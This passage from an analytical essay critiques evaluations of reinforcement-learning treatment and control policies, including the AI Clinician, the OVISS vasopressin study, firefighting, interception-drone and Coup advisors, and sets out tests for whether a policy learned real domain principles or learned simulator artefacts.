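Gottesman and colleagues had done this five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, using a similar policy and the same database. Three of them were also among the AI Clinician paper's five authors. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose, and got a U-shaped curve with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. Policies that recommended random doses or no treatment also produced U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, the three policies' results were indistinguishable.

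The policy of never treating produces this curve because the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients received more. The other curves look similar because most doses are small and a few are very large. Four of the five dose levels lie close to zero on the scale of the plot, so most recommended doses do too, whichever policy is used. Never treating also got the best score of all the policies in one version of weighted importance sampling.

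The learned policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first policy's treatment only 26% of the time. A patient's best treatment can't depend on a random starting point, so most of these recommendations can't have been the single best choice.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a similar problem in the AI Clinician's own results. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They attributed this to how deaths are counted. A patient who dies despite good care lowers the clinicians' estimate, but barely affects a policy's estimate if the policy would have chosen a different treatment.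 A policy can therefore get a high estimate by departing from the clinicians in the hardest cases.

They also criticised the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The averaged record may then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and a policy trained on it may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour steps, and it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of low blood pressure.

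Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this version was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing. The doctors had also tolerated that patient's low blood pressure for more than 10 hours, which suggests the case was unusual. These are good answers to the attempted reproduction.

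Their answer about the no-drug policy is weaker. They explained that its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. But this means the method can rate a dangerous policy above doctors because of which patients remain in the estimate. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs may still be judged on atypical patients. Publishing how many patients accounted for most of the weight in the estimate, and how sick they were, would have answered the objection more directly.

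In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, and they offer this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it, so each match there multiplies a record's weight by about 20 or more. They also acknowledge that their mortality plot is flawed because it averages the dose gap over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

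The AI Clinician's developers never presented it as ready for patients, and they called for prospective trials. Trials of its general strategy have so far been disappointing. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, finds that starting vasopressors early reduces fluid use but did not improve survival in two large randomised trials. The review attributes conflicting results in record-based studies mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions. Neither trial rules out a benefit from choosing doses for each patient, which is what the AI Clinician was meant to do.

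### The OVISS vasopressin study

A more recent study addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, but guidelines don't say exactly when. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for starting it.

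The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and checked it on another 628 from the same hospitals. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals in three datasets. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the only decision was whether to start vasopressin.

| In the three outside datasets | Clinicians | Rule |
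|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock to starting | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at starting (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at starting (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 reward points (95% interval 15 to 52), but these points are hard to interpret. According to *OVISS*, an independent appraisal by The Bottom Line, a patient earned one point for each hour survived, lost 20 for dying, and earned smaller amounts for improvements in measurements such as blood pressure. Without those smaller amounts, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44.

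Deaths are easier to understand. Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the clinician's action matched the rule in each hour, then compared the odds of death when care matched and when it didn't, giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that corresponds to a death rate of about 35%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

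Hour-by-hour matching uses far more of the data than requiring a match throughout. It also counts the many hours in which neither the rule nor the clinician started the drug. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule advised it, only 338 (14%) started it in the advised hour. At least 5,698 patients in the outside datasets would have received vasopressin under the rule but didn't. The study therefore has little direct evidence about patients treated exactly as the rule advises.

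### Whether sicker patients explain the OVISS result

Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding seriously and tested for it in several ways. One was the E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related both to matching the rule and to death to explain away the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (a protective ratio is first turned upside down), the formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

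When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough estimate of the risk ratio. Here that gives 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, the figure in the paper. An unrecorded variable that changed the likelihood of both matching and death by a factor of 1.46 could therefore account for the result. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect is 1.27, so a variable with a weaker influence would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain.

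That standard is not hard to meet in intensive care. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly affect the choice of drugs and the chance of survival by that much.

The researchers also ran two tests that should show no effect. In the first, they replaced the outcome, death, with whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), which is compatible with no effect. But sicker patients shouldn't be more likely to die in an odd hour, so this test could show no effect even if severity explained the main result. In the second, they replaced the rule with an arbitrary one, which was to start vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This is more reassuring because it suggests that matching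 an arbitrary early rule isn't associated with better survival.

However, the result was sensitive to the researchers' choices. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. When the policy gave slightly less weight to the distant future, the odds ratio became 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). In the largest dataset, adding information about hospitals and intensive care units gave 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). These estimates may all be compatible with a modest benefit, but a benefit that depends on using one-hour steps is hard to rely on.

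The size of the effects is another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS result, converted in the same rough way, is 0.90, which is better than the trials' estimate but within their interval. The kidney finding is harder to believe. Patients whose care matched the rule had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), although The Bottom Line reports that earlier trials had found little improvement in kidney function. The narrow interval accounts only for chance, and would be just as narrow if the patients whose care departed from the rule were sicker to begin with.

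A small study shows how easily agreement with a rule can be associated with survival. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. OVISS often advised starting below that dose. Yet mortality was again lower when care followed the hospital's protocol, at 30.6% compared with 52.6%. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when care departed from the protocol (1.08 to 4.85).

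One possible reason is that many of the patients whose care followed the protocol were less ill. About 63 of the 98 never reached the norepinephrine dose at which the protocol calls for vasopressin, so their doctors followed it simply by not giving vasopressin. De Nadal adjusted for several measures of severity, but warns that confounding may remain and that the study can't show causation.

### A randomised test of earlier vasopressin

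Randomisation removes the problem because severity no longer decides who receives which treatment. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) describes a trial, published in *JAMA* in 2026, that compared earlier and later vasopressin in 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals and found no benefit from starting earlier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes.

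This appears to be the VASSPR trial. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the trial's design, in which hospitals switch between two guidelines, one starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and the other at 0.4. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

If so, the difference between the two thresholds was larger than the difference between the OVISS rule (median starting dose 0.20) and the clinicians (0.37). A trial of nearly 4,000 patients should have had a good chance of detecting five fewer deaths per 100. The result is strong evidence against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors would save many lives by starting vasopressin earlier. But the trial did not test the rule, which uses several measurements to pick the hour for each patient. Testing it would require randomising patients or hospitals to the rule's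 advice. A Cleveland Clinic trial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, uses computer prompts but also compares early with standard timing.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Outcomes are hard to interpret, and some researchers still present agreement with clinicians as a main result. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy on the same Boston database and reports in the abstract that it reached 86.4% "terminal agreement" with clinicians, compared with 75% for an existing method. Terminal agreement measures how often the policy matched the clinicians in the last few steps of a patient's record. Over whole records, however, agreement fell from 68.7% to 64.2%.

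Wanjari argues that the last steps are the important ones. If the patient survived, the final treatment probably helped them recover enough to leave, and if the patient died, a match shows that the policy detected the emergency. By this reasoning, a match counts in the policy's favour whether the patient lived or died. Patients about to leave intensive care often need little or no treatment, so matches there may be easy to get. For patients who died, a match means that the policy would have given the treatment they received shortly before death, and the records can't show whether another treatment would have saved them.

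## Testing whether the policy learned the domain or the simulator

When experts agree with a policy that trained in a simulator without any expert examples, the policy has not necessarily learned domain principles, which are regularities of the real task that hold beyond the training simulator or dataset. In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft whose paths cross at the same level need separating, whatever software displays them.

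The policy may have learned to exploit a simulator artefact rather than learning the domain. A simulator artefact is a feature of the simulator that is absent from the real task and that a policy can exploit for reward. For example, if simulated pilots always respond after exactly ten seconds, a policy can score well by delaying every turn until the last moment that this response time allows.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

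An expert may agree with a co-pilot because of how its designers chose to reward it. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network to steer a small drone towards other drones. They rewarded it for keeping the target in the middle of the camera image, which encourages it to chase from behind. A pilot who approved of chasing from behind would mostly be agreeing with the designers.

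A short list of actions can have the same effect. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained a coordinator that chooses from 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or water sources, for ten simulated firefighting aircraft. Most of these tactics would probably look sensible to a firefighter. In the easier of two scenarios, choosing tactics at random contained 88% of the fires.

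A shortcut can also produce the same action as a principle. Suppose every conflict in a training simulator happens near one waypoint. A policy that turns aircraft whenever they approach that waypoint will give much the same instructions as one that compares their paths, so controllers who review those exercises will agree with both policies.

How far agreement should change our minds depends on how much likelier it is if the policy learned the principle. Suppose such a policy would match experts on 97% of routine decisions and 80% of critical ones, while a policy relying on an artefact would match them on 95% and 40%. Finding 97 matches in 100 routine cases multiplies the odds in favour of the principle by

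(0.97 / 0.95)^97 × (0.03 / 0.05)^3 ≈ 1.6

Finding eight matches in ten critical cases multiplies them by

(0.80 / 0.40)^8 × (0.20 / 0.60)^2 ≈ 28

Ten critical decisions therefore provide far more evidence than 100 routine ones. But this calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the reward didn't determine the critical choices. If it did, a policy that had learned no principle would make them too.

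Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nonetheless be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. This agreement would be hard to explain as a coincidence. But AlphaZero trained on the real rules of chess, so there were no simulator inaccuracies for it to learn. Simulated patients and fires are only approximations, so policies trained on them need more direct tests.

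### Comparing the policy with an exact optimum

In a simplified version of a task, one can often calculate the best action exactly. The calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards:

Q_t(s, a) = expected reward now + expected value of max_b Q_{t+1}(s′, b)

Here Q_t(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s at step t and acting optimally afterwards, and s′ is the state that follows. The cost of recommending a is

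max_b Q_t(s, b) − Q_t(s, a)

The value lost by taking the policy's recommended action instead of the optimal one is a more useful measure than a count of matches, because choosing the second-best action in a near-tie loses almost nothing but still counts as a mismatch. A policy that has learned the domain principle should lose little value in any state, and should switch recommendations close to where the optimal action changes. A policy that relies on a simulator artefact may do well in common states but switch in the wrong place, or never switch.

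The card game Coup contains a decision simple enough to solve by hand. Players hold hidden role cards and may lie about which roles they have. Anyone can challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. Huynh (2026), in *CoupVisor*, built an advisor that estimates the probability p that a claim is true. If a correct challenge gains G and a mistaken one loses L, challenging is worthwhile when

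(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

If a mistaken challenge loses three times what a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.25, which is the advisor's starting value for most claims. A tester could vary the stakes and check whether a learned policy's threshold follows the formula. A policy that had only learned which roles the simulated players tend to bluff about would not adjust its threshold this way.

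Testers should build the simplified task from the rules of the domain rather than from the simulator, because a policy that is exactly optimal for a faulty simulator fully exploits its faults. The AI Clinician's sepsis policy was exactly optimal, but only for a model of patients that its developers had estimated from hospital records.

### Changing the simulator's parameters

The next test varies conditions that the designers had fixed, such as the weather, how quickly a pilot responds or how opponents behave. After a modest change, a policy that learned a principle should still beat simple alternatives, and its advice should shift in the direction the domain requires. A policy that relied on the fixed value should lose most of its lead over those alternatives.

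Çetinkaya and colleagues scored each simulated fire from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means little damage, and a negative score means the fire escaped the region. They trained one coordinator on 150,000 fires that all started at the same point. It averaged 0.927 on fires that started there, but −0.069 when the starting point varied within an area of four square kilometres. A coordinator trained on varied starting points averaged 0.017 on the same varied fires, and random tactics averaged −0.122. The first coordinator still beat random tactics, so it had learned something general, but most of its high score depended on fires starting where they had in training.

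Without a simple baseline, testers can mistake a harder task for a brittle policy. When Çetinkaya and colleagues made the weather in the easier scenario hotter, drier and windier, the scores of their three main coordinators fell from between 0.94 and 0.97 to between 0.33 and 0.38. The scores of random tactics and a fixed rule fell further, from about 0.86 to between 0.12 and 0.15, so the best coordinator's lead over them roughly doubled.

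The simple alternatives should include doing nothing, as results from the game Coup show. In 500 simulated games, Huynh's advisor gave the recommendation that was right in hindsight at 57% of decision points. Never challenging would have been right at 82% of them, because most claims in the simulator were true. Players who seldom challenge would also agree with that policy most of the time.

Huynh reasonably warns that this doesn't make challenging a bad strategy, since the comparison measures only the losses from challenging. Real opponents could easily exploit a player who never challenges, but the simulated ones did not adapt to do so. A better test of the advisor would raise the opponents' bluffing rate until never challenging becomes a losing strategy. In Huynh's comparison of two groups of opponents, the advisor's F1 score for detecting false claims was 0.56 against mostly aggressive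 players and 0.28 against mostly honest ones, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. Much of that gap may exist only because honest players make false claims less often.

The reward is another setting to vary. Huynh first rewarded policies for gaining coins, keeping cards and matching the recorded action. On this measure, imitation scored 1.04 per game and a reinforcement learning method scored −0.29. Huynh then gave a point whenever the policy's action matched that of the player who went on to win, and reinforcement learning scored 6.74 to imitation's 3.38. Huynh attributes the reversal to the reward alone, but also increased the reinforcement learning run from 100 to 1,000 episodes. The new reward also measures agreement, with winners instead of experts, so a high score doesn't establish that the policy wins more games.

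### Moving the frozen policy to a second simulator

Varying a simulator's parameters leaves the assumptions built into its structure untested. A tester can check those by freezing the trained policy and running it in a simulator with a different structure. The policy will probably do somewhat worse there even if it learned real principles, because the new simulator may be harder. If it relied on artefacts of the first simulator, its performance should drop more than that of methods that never trained in that simulator.

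He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, ran this test on two tasks. One was controlling eight on-ramps of an expressway in Changchun, China. The other was managing a virtual power plant, a group of batteries, solar panels, electric vehicles and air-conditioning systems that software runs as a unit. They trained policies in fast, simplified simulators and tested them in more realistic ones that included lane changes by individual vehicles and voltage changes across the power network.

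| Controller | Fall in traffic throughput | Rise in power cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no training on the task | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, controlling equipment directly | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, setting modes for standard controllers | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| Language model trained on the task, setting modes for standard controllers | 3.8% | 5.6% |

The untrained model is a useful control because it can't have learned to exploit the fast simulators. The drop in its scores in the realistic simulators is therefore a rough estimate of how much harder they are. Direct reinforcement learning dropped nearly four percentage points more than the untrained model on both tasks, which is about what one would expect if it had learned some artefacts of the fast simulators. It had the best traffic score of the four in the fast simulator but the third best in the realistic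 one, so a developer who chose by the training simulator's score would have picked the wrong controller.

The trained language model lost the least. He et al. suggest that the model depends less on a simulator's fine details because it sets only the overall strategy. This is plausible, but the other reinforcement learning system also set only the strategy and lost more, so the choice of model or training method must matter too.

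A milder version of this test changes the location but keeps the same simulator. The firefighting study used a reconstruction of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California and an invented fire near a town in the Pyrenees. Each coordinator faced 1,000 fires in each place.

| Tactics chosen by | Palisades fires contained | Pyrenees fires contained |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
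| Coordinator trained on the Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random choice | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The coordinator trained on Palisades did statistically no better than random choice in the Pyrenees. On a third map, the Aegean island of Salamis, its average score was 0.38, below random choice (0.42) and the fixed rule (0.59). The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees scored 0.79 there, and one trained on both Palisades and the Pyrenees scored 0.82. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that almost any tactics worked on Palisades, so training there did little to teach the coordinator which ones were better.

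An unfamiliar scenario label may explain part of the failure. Each coordinator receives the label as an input, and the Palisades coordinator had never seen the Pyrenees label in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coordinator trained on the Pyrenees also received an unfamiliar label in Palisades and did well. The study also appears to have trained each coordinator only once, and another run might have produced one that transferred better or worse.

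Two simulators can share a mistake, especially if their builders used the same data or textbook. The best second simulator therefore comes from a different team, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

### Replaying real events

Replaying real events exposes the policy to complications that no one thought to simulate. The tester gives the policy the information recorded up to each decision and notes its recommendation. A pit-stop policy, for instance, can work through a past race lap by lap. A policy that learned the domain should give sensible advice in situations that developed differently from its training episodes, whereas one that relied on simulator artefacts will tend to give odd advice when the data are late, incomplete or outside the usual range.

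A replay, like hospital records, can't show what would have happened if the policy's action had been taken instead of the recorded one, so it is a much better test of how the policy responds to real inputs than of the outcomes of its actions.

van Hamersveld and colleagues could go further because their policy controlled a real aircraft. They introduced reality in stages. At first, the aircraft really flew, but software drew a virtual target on its camera image, which separated problems with steering from problems with detecting the target. The aircraft passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving one in four of eight. Against a real drone, they counted three successes in six, with human pilots taking over each time to prevent a collision.

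The flights exposed two differences from the simulator. The policy had trained on measurements arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but the aircraft's software at first delivered only 10 to 20. The simulator sometimes hid the real target from the camera but never included a false target. In the first attempt against a real drone, the aircraft chased what was probably a bird or another aircraft.

After the flights, the researchers found a bug in the training physics that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still worked in the air, which is encouraging evidence of robustness but also means that success in real conditions doesn't prove the simulator was right. We also don't know how often success in this simulator leads to success in flight, because the team trained more than 120 policies and reported only the one that worked.

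### Changing one feature at a time

The tests described so far change many things at once. To find out what a policy is responding to, a tester can make two copies of a case that differ in one feature. Experts should decide beforehand which changes ought to affect the advice, and in which direction. If the policy learned the domain, its advice should shift in that direction after a relevant change and stay the same after an irrelevant one. A policy that learned an artefact of the simulator may instead respond to irrelevant changes and ignore relevant ones.

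Early policies in the interception project received an irrelevant input, the time since the start of the engagement. In training, this was always a small number. In test flights, the controller ran continuously while the pilot switched its authority on and off, so the clock reached values far beyond any in training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. Adding an hour to the clock in the simulator would probably have exposed the problem before the test flights. The researchers removed the input, which had added nothing useful.

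The same project shows that a test can identify what a policy responds to without explaining why. In both the simulator and the air, the final policy swung the rudder from side to side, so that the aircraft yawed visibly even in level flight. The swings shrank as the target came closer, and when the researchers fed the policy a false distance, the size of the swings changed to match that distance.

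The evidence counted against several explanations for the swings. If the policy were using them to view the target from different angles and judge its distance, a perfect camera should have made them unnecessary, but they continued. They did not seem to help the aircraft find a lost target again, and they were not a way of braking, since airspeed was about the same without them. The faulty physics also seemed an unlikely cause, because removing the policy's control of the rudder did less harm in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

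Finally, the researchers replaced the policy's rudder commands with those of a conventional stabiliser, and the interception rate hardly fell. They suspected that the rudder swings earned some reward but could not confirm it. Earlier policies, trained with weaker penalties for flying at steep angles to the airflow, had made a similar movement with the elevator, the control that pitches the nose up and down. That suggests the swings came more from the details of training than from the demands of interception. Van Hamersveld and colleagues do not settle the question and call the policy something of a black box.

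A co-pilot may have similar habits, such as always advising a small extra dose. If experts can't explain the habit and the co-pilot performs just as well without it, removing it seems wise.

Changing one feature at a time requires care, because the features of a real case are connected. Doubling a patient's heart rate without changing blood pressure or breathing may create a patient who could not exist, and a strange response to that patient would be weak evidence about what the policy learned.

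### Testing against hazards that experts wrote

Experts often can't say which action is best but can name some that are clearly dangerous. In a hazard test, the experts describe those actions in advance, and the tester counts how often the policy recommends them. Where the simulator's penalty for these actions is missing or weak, a policy that has learned the relevant principle should still avoid them, while one that learned from a simulator artefact may recommend them.

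Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the AI Clinician against four such hazards, which cover recommending too much or too little fluid or vasopressor. Three of the AI Clinician's original developers co-wrote the paper.

| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Clinicians' unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
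| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure but signs of fluid overload: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Across all 984,269 decisions, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe ones and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The AI did significantly better on three of the hazards, but the difference on the third hazard in the table was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe action, and its unsafe decisions fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

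These improvements are modest and may overstate the policy's safety. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although a single patient contributed many. If clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, the definition probably counted some reasonable care as unsafe. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, and acknowledged that some were near the end of life.

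Another problem is that the developers penalised the retrained policy for four hazards and then counted the same four hazards in the training data. The new policy gave more low doses of vasopressors. This may have been good treatment for low blood pressure, or merely a way around the first hazard's definition, which covers only patients who receive no vasopressor, so even a uselessly small dose avoids the penalty. Expert definitions can have artefacts too, so testers should keep some hazards out of training and check whether the policy's way of avoiding the others makes medical sense.

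### Having experts inspect whole simulated trajectories

A hazard list covers only the mistakes that someone expected. Experts can look for the others by stepping through a policy's plan and checking for anything that could not happen. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this and tries it on a reproduction of the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician's patient model works as a simulator because it generates a next state from any state and treatment.

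1. Select suspicious cases. Ji and colleagues looked for treatments that were rare in the records and much more aggressive than usual, and for patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one.
2. Simulate several possible futures for each patient under the policy.
3. Have clinicians compare them with the patient's full medical record.
4. Turn each oddity into a question that the whole dataset can answer.

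If the policy learned medicine, clinicians should be able to follow a simulated patient's course even where they would have chosen differently. They should find recoveries without a cause, or drugs without their usual effect, if it learned artefacts of the simulator instead.

One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy instead recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg/kg/min. According to Ji and colleagues, this would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of getting the vasopressor. Doctors would normally wean patients off the drug and watch them for a while before discharging them from intensive care.

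This recommendation would not have counted as any of the four hazards in the later safety study. The vasopressor hazard starts above 0.65 µg/kg/min and the fluid hazard above 240 ml an hour, and these doses are below both limits. Someone had to look at the decision itself, as with the air traffic agents that kept aircraft apart without ensuring separation.

Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after choosing comfort care. In all five simulated futures, the patient survived for at least 90 days with limited fluids and vasopressors, which don't treat cancer.

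Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two hand-picked patients are not enough evidence to reject a model, so they also compared simulated patients with the training records. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still receiving vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

Some of this came from how the data handled time. The records stopped after 20 four-hour steps, even if a patient was still in intensive care. The original method then added an artificial final step, straight to "survived" or "died". The model couldn't tell these cut-offs from real departures, so it learned that a very sick patient's stay might end at any moment. Ji and colleagues simulated the clinicians' own decisions and confirmed that the fault lay in the model. The simulated stays should have lasted about as long as the real ones, but far more of them ended early.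 This check takes little effort and doesn't require a learned policy.

The aggressive doses probably came from small samples. Patients were in the heart patient's state 632 times in the training records. Clinicians had chosen the policy's preferred treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. They had chosen the most common treatment 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived, or 92%. If both treatments were equally good, the chance of six survivors in six would be

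0.92^6 ≈ 61%

A treatment's perfect record over six patients is almost no evidence that it works. But the algorithm compared averages without considering sample size, and a search through many rare treatments is likely to find one with a perfect record by luck.

The policy often chose treatments that clinicians had rarely given. In the 100 states where its choice was rarest, clinicians had made that choice an average of 6.4 times per state. Their usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of those states, while the policy recommended one in 87.

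Trajectory inspection relies on experts to recognise what is impossible, but they may also reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. The counting step partly guards against this. An expert's surprise is stronger evidence when, as here, it leads to a cause in the data that anyone can check.

### Probing for learned concepts

The tests above examine what a policy does. Researchers can also look for the principle inside the model. The usual method, probing, trains a simple second model to predict a concept, such as king safety in chess, from the first model's internal activity. Researchers used probing to find human concepts in AlphaZero. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

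Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a model generalises instead. They give it a small amount of data for a new task that depends on the supposed principle, then examine how it fills in the rest. For a principle that sorts situations into a limited number of states, and tasks with yes-or-no answers, they use two scores:

respecting state = share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

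distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same answer

Both scores are averaged over many small, randomly generated tasks. Both are needed because a model that gives the same answer to everything scores a perfect 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Then they trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have predicted the remaining forces easily. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems were tested. In the board game Othello, a similar model tended to group positions by which moves were legal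 next, so it tended not to distinguish between different positions that allowed the same moves.

These results are a strong warning against inferring from accurate predictions that a model has learned the underlying principle, and agreement with experts is a kind of accurate prediction. The orbit model may still be useful. Kepler predicted orbits very well before Newton explained them, and a co-pilot that works by rules of thumb may be fine as long as the task stays the same. But Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on their test also did better when trained for new tasks that relied on the principle, so whether a co-pilot has learned the principle matters most when conditions change.

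A policy may also have learned a real principle that the experts lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such principles in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They kept only AlphaZero concepts that they could teach to another AI program and that didn't appear in human games, then taught these to four leading grandmasters through example positions. All four did better after studying the concepts than before, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

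With only four players, practice may explain some of the gain. Still, this test is more demanding than measuring agreement, because the experts did not already hold the idea and had to apply it to new positions. It would be harder to run in medicine, where doctors might learn to apply a simulator artefact just as consistently, and only patients' outcomes would show that it was wrong.

Probes have other limits. The researcher has to state the principle precisely, which is easy for gravity and very hard for good judgement in intensive care. Most probes also require access to the model's internals or the ability to retrain it, which hospitals that buy a co-pilot seldom have. And a policy can contain the right concept but fail to use it because its reward was badly chosen. So for most co-pilots, the behavioural tests are the better place to start.

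### Tests and verdicts

| Test | Case | Verdict | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | Coup challenges (Huynh) | No verdict, but a formula to test policies against | Whether the simplified task keeps what matters |
| Changed parameters | Fire coordinator trained on one starting point (Çetinkaya and colleagues) | Mostly failed, with a small lead over random tactics | Conditions that nobody varied |
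| Second simulator | Direct control of traffic and power (He and colleagues) | Probably learned some artefacts | Mistakes that both simulators share |
| Real events | Interception policy (van Hamersveld and colleagues) | Partly passed, despite faulty training physics | Events that are too rare to appear in the test |
| One changed feature | The same policy's rudder | Unexplained; the swings follow estimated distance | Why the policy responds as it does |
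| Hazards written by experts | AI Clinician (Festor and colleagues) | Slightly safer than clinicians on three of four hazards, as defined | Every danger missing from the list |
| Inspected trajectories | Reproduction of the AI Clinician (Ji and colleagues) | Failed, with causes traced to time limits and small samples | Faults that look plausible to experts |
| Concept probe | Orbit model (Vafa and colleagues) | Failed; accurate orbits without Newton's laws | Whether the model uses the concept when it acts |

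## Worked case: pit-stop advice in Formula 1

The pit-stop study by Méndez and Thraves includes an exact optimum, a replay of real races and a review of the cases where its policy disagreed with real teams. The policy learned in a simulator without copying strategists' decisions, so its 94% agreement with the teams could be informative. The appendices give enough detail to check what that 94% consists of.

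### The decision and the simulator

Near the end of each lap, a strategist decides whether the driver should stay out or stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. Softer tyres are faster when new but wear out sooner, and the rules require each driver to use at least two kinds of tyre in a dry race. A stop loses 19 to 30 seconds at the eight circuits in the study. After an accident, officials may send out a safety car, which slows the whole field, and a stop then loses 59 to 69% of the usual time.

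Méndez and Thraves built their simulator from public timing data, using only what was known before each race. For each circuit, one regression predicts lap times from the fuel load, the tyres, the driver's recent pace and nearby traffic. Another estimates the chance of overtaking from the predicted gap between two cars. Rivals stop when a model of past drivers' decisions predicts they would, and safety cars appear at random.

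The tyre model had little data on the softest tyre at five of the eight circuits, where drivers had used it for five stints or fewer in the previous three seasons (a stint is a run of laps on one set of tyres). In the American data, the soft tyre looked slower than the hard one when new. The researchers therefore pooled data from the circuits and required softer tyres in the model to be faster when new and to wear faster. That requirement is sound, but it doesn't determine how much faster softer tyres wear.

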